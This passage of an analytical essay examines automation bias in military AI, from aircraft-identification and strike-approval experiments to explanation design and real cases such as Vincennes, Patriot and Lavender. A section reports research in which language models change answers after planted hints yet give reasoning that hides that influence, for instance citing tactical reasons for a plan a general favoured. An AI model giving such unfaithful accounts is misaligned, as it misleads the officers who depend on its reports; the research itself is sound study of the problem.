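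It would also mean that the figures for wrong advice understate how often people followed it when it contradicted them, because wrong advice can change only an initially correct answer. If first answers in these rounds were about as accurate as they were during practice, cadets switched in roughly 11 per cent of the cases where wrong advice contradicted them (8.3/0.77), and civilians in 35 per cent (18.2/0.52). That would make the difference between the groups even larger.

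### Training or skill?

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training probably contributed to the difference, but say they can't prove it. West Point teaches all the cadets about AI, and they expect to use AI systems in their careers.

The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians were right 52 per cent of the time in practice, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers. Switching to advice that is right half the time would not, on average, make someone who is guessing less accurate, but it would make a cadet who is right three times in four less accurate.

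The statistical adjustment includes practice results, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. Someone who guesses will get at least four of the five right about 19 per cent of the time, and someone who is normally right 75 per cent of the time will get three or fewer right about 37 per cent of the time. Part of the remaining difference could therefore come from skill. A command might be able to reduce automation bias by training its officers to recognise aircraft better, without teaching them about AI.

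The groups also took part at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person probably still knows little about AI. These points are more convincing about the task than about the advice, because people's willingness to accept an answer from an "AI algorithm" could well have changed in three years.

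The civilians came from nine countries, but the cadets all came from one academy, where 236 of the 529 students contacted completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. Cadets are also years away from command, so the study can't show how a colonel with twenty years' experience would behave.

The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was human or an AI made almost no difference to the cadets. The civilians changed their answer in about 11.5 per cent of cases under either description.

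It makes sense in real life to give more weight to a tested system, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to accuracy, so responding to it did not help the cadets. A supplier who labels a product "extensively tested" could therefore get careful officers who ask about testing to accept more of its wrong recommendations, which is why those officers need to see the test results.

### Do soldiers prefer human intelligence?

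Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky studied 2,015 Israeli military personnel in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in targeting and ran two experiments to test its effect on decisions. The project plan, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes simulated scenarios in which personnel assess intelligence from either AI or human analysts.

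*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than AI, especially when expected collateral damage was high. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The experiment found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations.

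Much of the legal debate assumes that soldiers will defer to the machine. This finding makes that assumption harder to treat as established, because the study used a large military sample and a realistic screen.

The study's abstract and Shereshevsky's essay both describe a preference between sources, which the abstract reports as algorithmic aversion. Neither describes a correct answer to the strike decisions, so they don't show whether the soldiers relied on AI too little. If human intelligence officers were more accurate than the AI, it would be appropriate to approve fewer strikes on the AI's recommendation.

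A lower approval rate for AI proposals doesn't rule out automation bias. Suppose 60 of 100 proposed strikes are justified, and officers approve 80 when people propose them but 70 when an AI proposes the same strikes. The officers prefer the human source, but they still approve at least ten unjustified strikes on the AI's recommendation.

The larger gap at high collateral damage could also arise without any special dislike of machines. Suppose an officer thinks a human analyst's targets are right 95 per cent of the time and an AI's 90 per cent. If few bystanders are at risk and the officer requires 80 per cent confidence to approve a target, the officer approves both. If many are at risk and the officer requires 93 per cent, the officer approves only the human's target. A small difference in expected accuracy can produce a large difference in approvals when the required confidence falls between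 the two accuracy estimates.

According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's post *AI for Military Support* (2026), "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. A reader's comment under the post indicates that the extra information, three items of source data, appeared in the second experiment. If it appeared only there, other differences between the experiments may have helped to close the gap. Closing the gap also doesn't necessarily improve decisions, since officers could become equally willing to approve a bad target from either source.

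According to the same comment, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Such differences may depend little on AI and more on how bad each person thinks a wrong strike would be.

Personnel may behave differently when researchers are watching. One reason to suspect this is that Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported that Israel used the system of that name in Gaza with little human oversight. However, Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably incorrect.

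### Attitudes are a poor guide to reliance

Paul Lushenko has studied how officers at American war colleges, which prepare them for senior posts, think about trusting military AI. He and Robert Sparrow have also surveyed cadets. According to Kahn and colleagues, this research shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

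War-college officers are closer to command than cadets or students, so their opinions are useful to anyone designing a system or deciding how to introduce it. But trusting a system is different from relying on it, and officers' questionnaire answers may not predict what they do with a recommendation.

In the cadet study, cadets averaged 0.61 and civilians 0.59 on a general measure of trust in AI that runs from 0 to 1. Yet the civilians were about twice as likely to follow wrong advice. Once the researchers adjusted for the other differences, general attitudes to AI didn't predict who would follow it.

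Specific beliefs about AI may be more revealing. Civilians who agreed that AI is more accurate than people outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points. The cadets were also more likely than the civilians to call AI both exciting and dangerous, so asking whether an officer is for or against AI would miss most of how the two groups differ.

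### Why the results differ

The table compares the main designs.

| Experiment | Participants | Could they check the advice? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone mission with a robot | 135 and 423 civilians | Only against their memory | Reversals after the robot disagreed |
| Identifying aircraft | 9,000 adults, later 236 cadets | Yes, in the easier rounds | Switches to right and wrong advice |
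| Approving strikes | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | They had more detail in some scenarios | Approvals on AI and on human intelligence |
| Attitudes to military AI | Officers at US war colleges | They had no target to identify | Stated trust |

Some of the apparent conflict comes from how researchers count. The 58 per cent in the robot experiment can't be compared directly with the 3.9 per cent for the cadets, because the first is a share of disagreements and the second is a share of all counted trials.

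The results can be compared roughly by estimating how often people followed the machine when it was wrong. When the robot disagreed in the laboratory, people reversed 58.3 per cent of their answers and their accuracy fell by 18.3 points. If first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed, people must have switched to a wrong answer in about 38 per cent of disagreements and to a right one in about 20 per cent. The robot disagreed in half of all trials and was wrong in half of all trials, so people followed it in about 38 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. In the aircraft task, the figures are 18 per cent for the civilians and 8 per cent for the cadets. These differences are still large, but much smaller than the gap between 58 and 3.9 per cent.

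Being able to check the advice probably explains part of the remaining difference. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare the advice with the picture and a guide, while those in the drone mission had only a fading memory to check it against. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which AI-generated inputs made no detectable difference to people's decisions. The researchers suggest that participants had enough confidence in what they could see for themselves, but warn against concluding that such systems would have no effect in real operations.

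The same officer may respond very differently to different kinds of recommendation. An officer can check a box drawn round a vehicle against the image underneath, but has no similar way to check a risk score based on thousands of intercepted messages. People might well resist bad advice in the first case and accept it in the second.

The robot and aircraft experiments also differ from the Israeli study in asking people for their own answer first. Personnel in the Israeli study assessed intelligence that another person or a machine had produced. That is closer to the position of an officer who receives a nominated target, but without a first answer, researchers can't tell whether the recommendation changed anyone's mind. They can only compare groups that received it from different sources.

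The robot and aircraft experiments are a limited test of under-reliance because the advice in both was right only about half the time. Anyone who could do the task better than chance did best by ignoring it, so low rates of switching look like good judgment. With a good system, rarely switching would be harmful. A cadet who is right 77 per cent of the time and never switches would get about 77 of 100 aircraft right, while always following advice that is right 95 per cent of the time would get about 95.

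The cadets might follow a better adviser more often. They responded to the description of the testing, which suggests they would take account of a good record. But the experiment never gave them a true record, so it can't show whether they would respond to one by the right amount.

Finally, these were simulations and surveys, so no lives were at stake and no superior was waiting for a list of targets. Kahn and colleagues add that an armed force could order its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Testing individual officers for bias wouldn't reveal this over-reliance, because it would come from the procedure.

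### Questions the experiments leave open

The drone mission had 12 trials and the aircraft task ten, so neither could show how people behave after months of working with a reliable system. If a system is wrong once in 100 recommendations, there is only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing an error in ten trials. Older research on automation suggests that people become less watchful when a system performs steadily, so short tests with frequent errors may overstate how alert they would be in service.

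The aircraft task also didn't test for errors of omission, such as overlooking a launcher the software hasn't marked, because every participant knew there was an aircraft to identify.

Participants in both tasks had to choose between two identifications. They couldn't ask the drone for a second pass, consult another sensor or refer the case to someone else. When an officer has time to check, the most important effect of AI advice may be on whether they do, and counting how often participants switched identifications can't measure that. Neither task attached a probability to the advice, so they provide no evidence about how people use a label such as "hostile, 90 per cent".

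Commanders also rarely decide alone. An analyst may accept an AI recommendation before it reaches the commander, who may then take it for the staff's own conclusion. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with teams to study how organisations affect the use of AI. Such experiments could show whether a second reader catches mistakes or just assumes that the first reader has checked.

There is even less evidence about plans. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes a trial at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, with two teams of eight US Army majors and lieutenant colonels. One team planned by hand and the other used software, chiefly a planning tool called CADET. The experimenters had worried that such software would make officers plan by the book and become predictable. They found no sign of this, but with only one team in each condition, differences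 between the officers could easily have hidden an effect. The trial also tested whether the tool made planning more rigid, not whether the officers could recognise a bad plan.

A more useful experiment on targeting would give experienced officers a system with a known error rate, real images with confirmed answers and the option of checking again. Researchers would need about 170 wrong recommendations in each group to have a good chance of telling a group that follows 8 per cent of them from one that follows 18 per cent. If the system errs once in 100 cases, each group would need about 17,000 recommendations in total. Researchers can save time by planting extra errors, but officers who notice them may become more careful than they would be with the real system.

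## Does an explanation help the commander judge the recommendation?

An explanation helps a commander only if it makes them more likely to follow right recommendations and less likely to follow wrong ones. In several experiments, explanations made people more likely to follow both. The results were better when an explanation gave people a quick way to check the answer.

### What the screen can show

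Software can add several things to a box labelled "hostile, 90 per cent", and people call all of them explanations.

| What the officer sees | Example at the road junction | What the officer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence used | The image without the box, and its age | Whether the vehicle looks like a launcher and the picture is recent |
| Features that counted | A highlight over the rear of the vehicle | Whether there is a launch rail there |
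| Similar past cases | Three earlier vehicles and what they turned out to be | Whether this vehicle resembles them |
| Written rationale | "It has a launch rail and came from a military depot" | Each claim, if the officer can get at its source |
| Confidence figure | 90 per cent | Nothing about this vehicle |
| Known limits | "Often mistakes drilling rigs for launchers" | Whether this could be a drilling rig |

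*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) distinguishes local explanations, which account for a single output, from global ones, which describe how a model behaves in general. An officer can learn a global explanation, such as a list of known limits, before the mission, but has to read a local one while the vehicle is moving.

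### Acceptance is the wrong measure

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations to engage, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, an officer follows 72 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the officer follows 81 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones, and so makes 17 errors instead of 24. But if a missed launcher counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong strike as a loss of 19, the total loss rises from 132 to 161. An explanation that led the officer to follow 81 of the right recommendations and only 4 of the wrong ones would reduce the loss to 85.

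Studies that measure only trust or approval can't distinguish these cases. The finding in "Black Box Warfare" that explanatory features made Israeli personnel less averse to AI has this limit, as does a pilot study for a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In that study, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), 263 civilians chose which casualty to treat in written scenarios, then rated their trust in a simulated decision-maker that had made the same choice or the opposite one. Some saw its reasons, some could click a button to see them, and others got none.

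People trusted the decision-maker more when it agreed with them. Those who got no explanation tended to trust it less, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.10). Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations had the most effect on people who already agreed with the decision-maker, but their regression doesn't support this. The relevant terms are far from significant, and the estimates suggest that leaving out the explanation mattered more to people who disagreed. The scenarios also had no right answers, so the study can't show whether explanations helped anyone judge better.

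An explanation can make people more accurate without helping them judge the AI's recommendations. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent of the time with an AI that was right 87 per cent of the time by itself. When the AI is that much better than people, anything that persuades them to agree with it will improve their results, even a bad explanation.

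Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks, one of which was the law-school test that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. In the other two, people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence figure. Some also saw an explanation. In the review tasks, this highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer.

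On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when highlights were added as an explanation. The explanations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. The law-school questions showed the same pattern, although a person had written those explanations from a test-preparation book. Clearer explanations may therefore not solve the problem, because a fluent argument for a wrong answer is also persuasive.

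Book reviews were a partial exception, because highlights raised accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong about them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of these mistakes obvious and learned to rely on the AI less.

Highlights can also hide the evidence against an answer. In one review, the opening was favourable but the ending was not, and a reader who saw only the favourable sentence highlighted could easily have stopped there. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting the evidence for both answers, which seemed to make people less likely to accept wrong advice but also reduced their gains when the AI was right. They then showed the opposing evidence only when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the low-confidence answers less often, but doubting an answer didn't tell them what the right one was, and their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

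### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking it.

They tested this with mazes in five studies involving 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80 per cent of the time. Some people saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the route to it drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

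In the easy and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the hard mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people shown the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Following a line is quicker than solving a maze of that size. Writing out the same route as "left, up, right" didn't help, because people had to trace it themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

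In another version, the route changed colour after it went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this followed a wrong suggestion, though each saw only about three wrong ones. The result shows that people will reject an answer they can see is wrong, but not that software can usually give such a warning, because a program that could detect the wall could also have avoided the mistake.

A route drawn through a maze is close to a proof, because a route that crosses no walls must lead out. A highlight over the back of a vehicle only shows the officer where to look, and the officer still has to decide whether the shape is a launch rail or a drill mast. Software could give warnings that are as easy to check as the maze route about simpler matters, such as an image being six hours old or two reports placing the same vehicle in different towns.

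### Making people think before they see the advice

Another approach changes when people see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates most. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it had missed that ingredient, so people could see the mistake in the list of ingredients on the screen.

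Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. The researchers tried to make others think by having them either answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

| | No AI | Explanation straight away | Designs that made people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
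| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation straight away did far worse than people working alone. The other designs recovered part of that loss but didn't raise overall accuracy, because people also made less use of the AI's right answers. The averages in the table imply that, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67 per cent of the time under the other designs.

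Designs that are equally accurate overall can differ greatly in their value to a commander. If officers reacted the same way to 100 recommendations, 75 of them right, the designs that make people think would prevent four wrong strikes and lose about four sound ones. That is an excellent trade if a wrong strike is 19 times as bad as a missed launcher, but a similar trade in missile defence would be a poor one if a missed missile is nine times as bad as a wasted interceptor.

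The study found no significant differences between the designs, so it doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting or asking. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a command that chooses software by its officers' preferences may pick the wrong version.

Having an officer answer before seeing the software's recommendation is also harder to arrange in a headquarters than in a laboratory. If the officer's list contains only vehicles the software has nominated, the officer already knows the recommendation for each one. The officer could form an independent view only if the list also included vehicles the software had cleared, and reviewing those would take more of the officer's time.

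Srivastava and colleagues tested whether it helps to show people the situation first. Participants played a commander in orbit around Mars who had to decide whether to land an uncrewed probe. Some first looked at the satellites, dust storms and entry angle, while others went straight to charts of the proposed trajectory. Everyone gave their own judgment before learning the AI's and then made a final decision.

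Srivastava and colleagues tested 90 people with an AI that was always right about the trajectory, and another 90 with one that was right 60 per cent of the time and failed under a particular condition. They report that seeing the situation first improved people's judgments both before and after the AI's advice, and made them better at working out when the AI failed. This approach needs no access to the model, so it works with an opaque one. But each group had only about 15 people, and participants had no time limit. Officers may also find it harder to learn when a system fails if it errs much less than 40 per cent of the time.

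### Confidence figures and hedged words

A confidence figure doesn't explain why a vehicle might be hostile, but an officer can use it to decide which recommendations to spend time checking. The AI that helped with the beer reviews made eight mistakes on 50 reviews, seven of them among the 25 where its confidence was lowest. Checking only those 25 answers would have covered all but one of the mistakes. The researchers had recalibrated that system's confidence figures beforehand, so an uncorrected figure may deserve much less weight.

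It is less clear whether people use the figure well. Everyone who received help in that experiment saw the confidence figure, so the gain from 82 to 89 per cent may have come entirely from the AI's answers. *To Trust or to Think* included a version that showed the AI's confidence only when the AI was unsure. People who saw this warning did not do significantly better than those who saw the explanation alone.

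A language model can also hedge in words, for example by writing that a vehicle "may be" a launcher. Officers could disagree about what such words mean, as they do with "reasonable certainty". Hedges are useful only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. A command can check this by testing the model and comparing how often its hedged and unhedged answers are right.

### Is the explanation true of the model?

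A highlight or a written reason may look convincing without describing how the system produced its output. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects that process.

Many highlights come from a second program that examines the model from outside. LIME, which produced the AI's highlights in the review tasks, makes slightly altered copies of the input, such as a review with some words removed, and records how the model's score changes. It then fits a simple formula to those changes and highlights the words with the most weight in the formula. The formula only approximates the model. Srivastava and colleagues consider LIME and a similar method, SHAP, unsuited to urgent, high-stakes decisions because a small change in the input can drastically change the explanation, and SHAP can take a lot of computing time.

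The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that when the stakes are high, developers should use models simple enough to read instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. Any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched it perfectly would make the model unnecessary. A readable model might add three points for a launch rail and two for a military escort. An officer could then see that a drilling rig had scored three points because its mast was mistaken for a launch rail, and reject the result.

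Reading the rule also exposes mistakes in a model that has a good record. A doctor who saw that a model treated asthma as lowering the risk of death from pneumonia would object at once. Rudin's proposal seems most practical for rankings built from a short list of facts. It is harder to apply to drone images or intercepted speech, where nobody can write out a clear rule. A readable score also depends on its inputs, so if an opaque model decides whether there is a launch rail, the commander is still relying on an opaque judgment.

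A reasoning model's written steps seem to offer another way to judge its recommendation. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether those steps mention what changed an answer. Young gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with a planted hint pointing to a wrong answer. A hint might be a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, or a false statement that the model had chosen it before.

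In 10,276 cases, the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. Another AI classified the written reasoning as acknowledging the hint's influence in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and was not strongly related to their size. It was 79 per cent for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 54 per cent for those presented as a professor's opinion and 36 per cent for those presented as an earlier answer.

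The figure for the professor depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. A looser method that accepted almost any mention of the professor gave 97 per cent. So the reasoning usually mentioned the professor's opinion, but often presented the answer as if it rested on something else. In a headquarters, an AI assistant could see in a draft order that the general favours a plan, recommend that plan, and give only tactical reasons.

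In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. An officer who reads only the final answer could therefore miss an influence that the working describes.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false, since any short account must omit something. They tested mostly small models. For some of these, other tests found that more than half of the reasoning labelled unfaithful did affect the answer. When they had one model write 16 explanations for each question, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint, a professor's opinion, rose to nearly 90 per cent. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in the formatting.

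The objection is fair about what "unfaithful" means, but it doesn't help an officer much. The officer will read one explanation, not 16, and that explanation may omit the influence that should have raised doubts.

A more direct test is to change a model's internal activity while it reasons. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave two small models chains of made-up facts to look up. As a model wrote down a step, they replaced its internal activity with activity from a run in which that step had a different result. If the model was using the step, its final answer should change to match the new result.

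It did so for 76.9 per cent of steps in the larger model. The usual test, which edits the written text instead, gave 88.2 per cent for the same model, overstating how faithful its reasoning was. In the smaller model, the share fell from 68 per cent for two-step chains to 30 per cent for six-step chains. These percentages won't apply to military models, because those are likely to be much larger and planning is far more complex than looking up invented facts. But they do show that a neat list of steps can include some that played no part in the answer.

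A model can faithfully report the reasoning that led it to a wrong answer, or support a right answer with reasons that played no part in reaching it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes this point about medical AI and concludes that testers must measure faithfulness separately from accuracy, for example by deleting a step to see whether the answer changes. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct. It also found that the reasoning tended to be less faithful to the final answer when the model was less certain of it. If military models behave the same way, their explanations will be least dependable in doubtful cases, when a commander most wants an explanation.

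### A reason to believe, or something to check?

Some people who work on military AI treat explanation as a condition of using it responsibly. Jeff Druce, a scientist at the contractor Charles River Analytics, says in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025) that a human can stay in the loop and trust the output only if there is a way to unpack the reasoning behind it. Filler's rule against using a system one can't reliably understand supports this view. An officer who can't say why a vehicle was a target will also struggle to answer for the strike.

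Druce's team is building a system that explains the decisions of software trained by trial and error, with different explanations for specialists and generalists. In the team's studies, the software performed well in some situations and badly in others. Druce reports that people given explanations understood the software better, used it more appropriately and trusted it more. This is the right kind of test because it measures whether people learned when to rely on the software. But JED gives no figures, and Druce's firm has an interest in the result.

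The opposing view is that a commander needs evidence about the target and can do without the model's reasons. The maze studies support this view because the explanations that worked let people check the answer itself. *Wires Crossed in A Digital World* (Chaparro Osman, Rebensky and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example from a tool that recommends articles to intelligence analysts. Two people thought aloud as they accepted or rejected its suggestions. Both considered the article's date, source, author and keywords, which they could see for themselves, and tended to reject irrelevant articles without opening them. Two people are too few to establish how analysts generally behave, but their approach seems sensible.

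I think the second view is closer to the evidence for a single target, although it goes too far in dismissing rationales. Suppose the software cites a launch rail as its reason for calling a vehicle hostile, when its score was really based on the road. The explanation is false about the model, but the officer can still look for the rail. Finding it would give the officer a reason to think the vehicle hostile that doesn't depend on the software, and not finding it would be a reason to look again. A rationale is useful to the extent that it makes claims somebody can check, and an officer who can't check any of them should not become more confident after reading it.

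Whether an explanation is faithful to the model matters more to the people who test and buy the system than to the commander. If the score depends on the road, the model will fail when the enemy changes roads, and an explanation that mentions only launch rails will hide this weakness. Testers have weeks to look for it by altering one thing in an image at a time and seeing what changes the score.

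### What there is time to read

An officer with 72 seconds for each recommendation can read fewer than 300 words at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute, which leaves no time to check them. The models in Young's study typically wrote between 827 and 3,818 tokens of reasoning per question, depending on the model. That is very roughly 600 to 2,900 words, which would take between two and a half and twelve minutes to read. A summary would be quicker to read, but it too may leave out what mattered.

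People in the review experiment spent about 17 seconds on each review, and highlights didn't improve their accuracy even though they had the whole text in front of them. In 72 seconds, an officer could perhaps check the image and consider whether one or two known sources of error apply to the vehicle. An officer facing an incoming missile may have no time to read anything, so only knowledge of the AI's limits learned beforehand can help. A staff with a night to study a plan can read the written reasoning line by line, pick out its assumptions about roads, fuel and enemy reserves, and send someone to check them.

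## What do real cases show about following and overriding the machine?

In 1988 the crew of an American warship misread instruments that were accurately tracking an airliner and shot it down, killing the people on board. In 2003 Patriot missile crews killed the crews of two friendly aircraft by acting on software that had wrongly classified the planes as missiles. Less is known about the recent cases in Gaza and Iran, because the armed forces involved have published little about what their software recommended.

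### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off on its scheduled route to Dubai. The airliner left from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays their position, speed and height.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the system had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But several of the crew remembered it descending towards them and speeding up, and one had reported a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship sent radio warnings and got no answer. Its missiles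 killed all 290 people on board the aircraft.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Intelligence reports had led the crew to expect an attack, and Fogarty thought the crew, under stress, had unconsciously fitted the readings to that expectation. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had tracked the same aircraft and decided it was no threat.

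Vincennes therefore looks like a case of people overriding a machine that was right, although Aegis only supplied measurements for the crew to interpret and never labelled the aircraft an airliner. P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) uses the case to make the opposite point, describing a crew that believed an F-14 symbol on the screen over the hard data. The Navy's report traces the F-14 identification to a crew member's reading of the code.

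The equipment made that misreading easier. It let an operator leave the code reader pointed at the airfield while the airliner flew away, so the operator probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The screens also showed height only as a number, so the crew had to compare successive readings during a gun battle to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

### The false missile warning of 1983

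Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported a false alarm.

He later explained that his training had taught him to expect a massive American attack, so five missiles made little sense. The satellite system was also new, and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radar had not confirmed any missiles, although it could have detected them only later in their flight. Investigators eventually blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

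Some invented numbers show why his reasoning was sound. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night was 1 in 10,000, and the system raised a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. An alarm would then mean about a 9 per cent chance of a real attack. If only 1 attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while false alarms usually showed a handful, the chance would fall to about 0.1 per cent. A satellite that looks for the flash of a rocket engine doesn't account for how rare attacks are or how unlikely one is to begin with so few missiles.

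The popular version of the Petrov story goes beyond the evidence. Most of the details come from Petrov himself, who said he had thought the odds that the warning was real were about even. He controlled no weapons, so if he had passed the warning on, others would have decided how to respond. He could also have been wrong to reason that a real attack would involve many missiles, since an attacker might open with a few aimed at Soviet command posts.

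### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based air defence system that classifies objects by features such as their speed and flight path. It can fire automatically or leave the decision to its crew. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning from a mission, killing both airmen.

The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received none. They believed the missile was coming for them, and they had about a minute to decide.

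A British board of inquiry thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. It also found that Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was likely to have. The battery was operating without its full communications equipment, so it had less contact with units that might have recognised the aircraft. Its crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system.

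A day or so later, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. The board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during a period in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 4,500 friendly flights for every missile. If each flight passed one battery, and the software misidentified one flight in 4,500 as a missile, about half of its missile warnings would be false.

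Ignoring Patriot would have been dangerous too, because the nine missiles were real. The 10 per cent threshold for firing an interceptor holds only if the track can't be an aircraft with people on board, and these crews couldn't rule that out.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli system that scores people by how likely they are to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Yuval Abraham for his 2024 report that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. According to the report, the army approved wide use of the system's lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that it was right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

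If the 90 per cent figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. Checking that a target was male would catch a woman listed by mistake, since Hamas's armed wing is male, but not a male civilian. That twenty-second check therefore adds almost nothing to the software's classification of men, who presumably made up most of the list.

Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's armed forces, said the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the 2021 war, he said, its new "machine" produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. The air force may not have got to the other half, so the figure doesn't show that reviewers rejected them.

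The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. No outsider has seen the records that could settle the dispute.

Later reporting focused more on what commanders had allowed. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each risked killing up to 20 civilians, far more than in earlier wars in Gaza. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law. Abraham's sources had also said the military allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

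Suppose software identifies militants with 90 per cent accuracy, and officers carry out 100 strikes on the people it identifies, each killing 15 bystanders. Ten of the targets are not militants, and 1,500 bystanders die. Perfect software would spare the ten, but 100 strikes would still kill 1,500 bystanders. The software can still raise the death toll by producing more targets. A rule that permits this many bystander deaths per strike does much more harm when a headquarters has 100 new targets a day than when it has 50 a year.

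### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said it was using various AI tools to manage the data. A primary school in the southern town of Minab was among the places hit that day, 28 February 2026.

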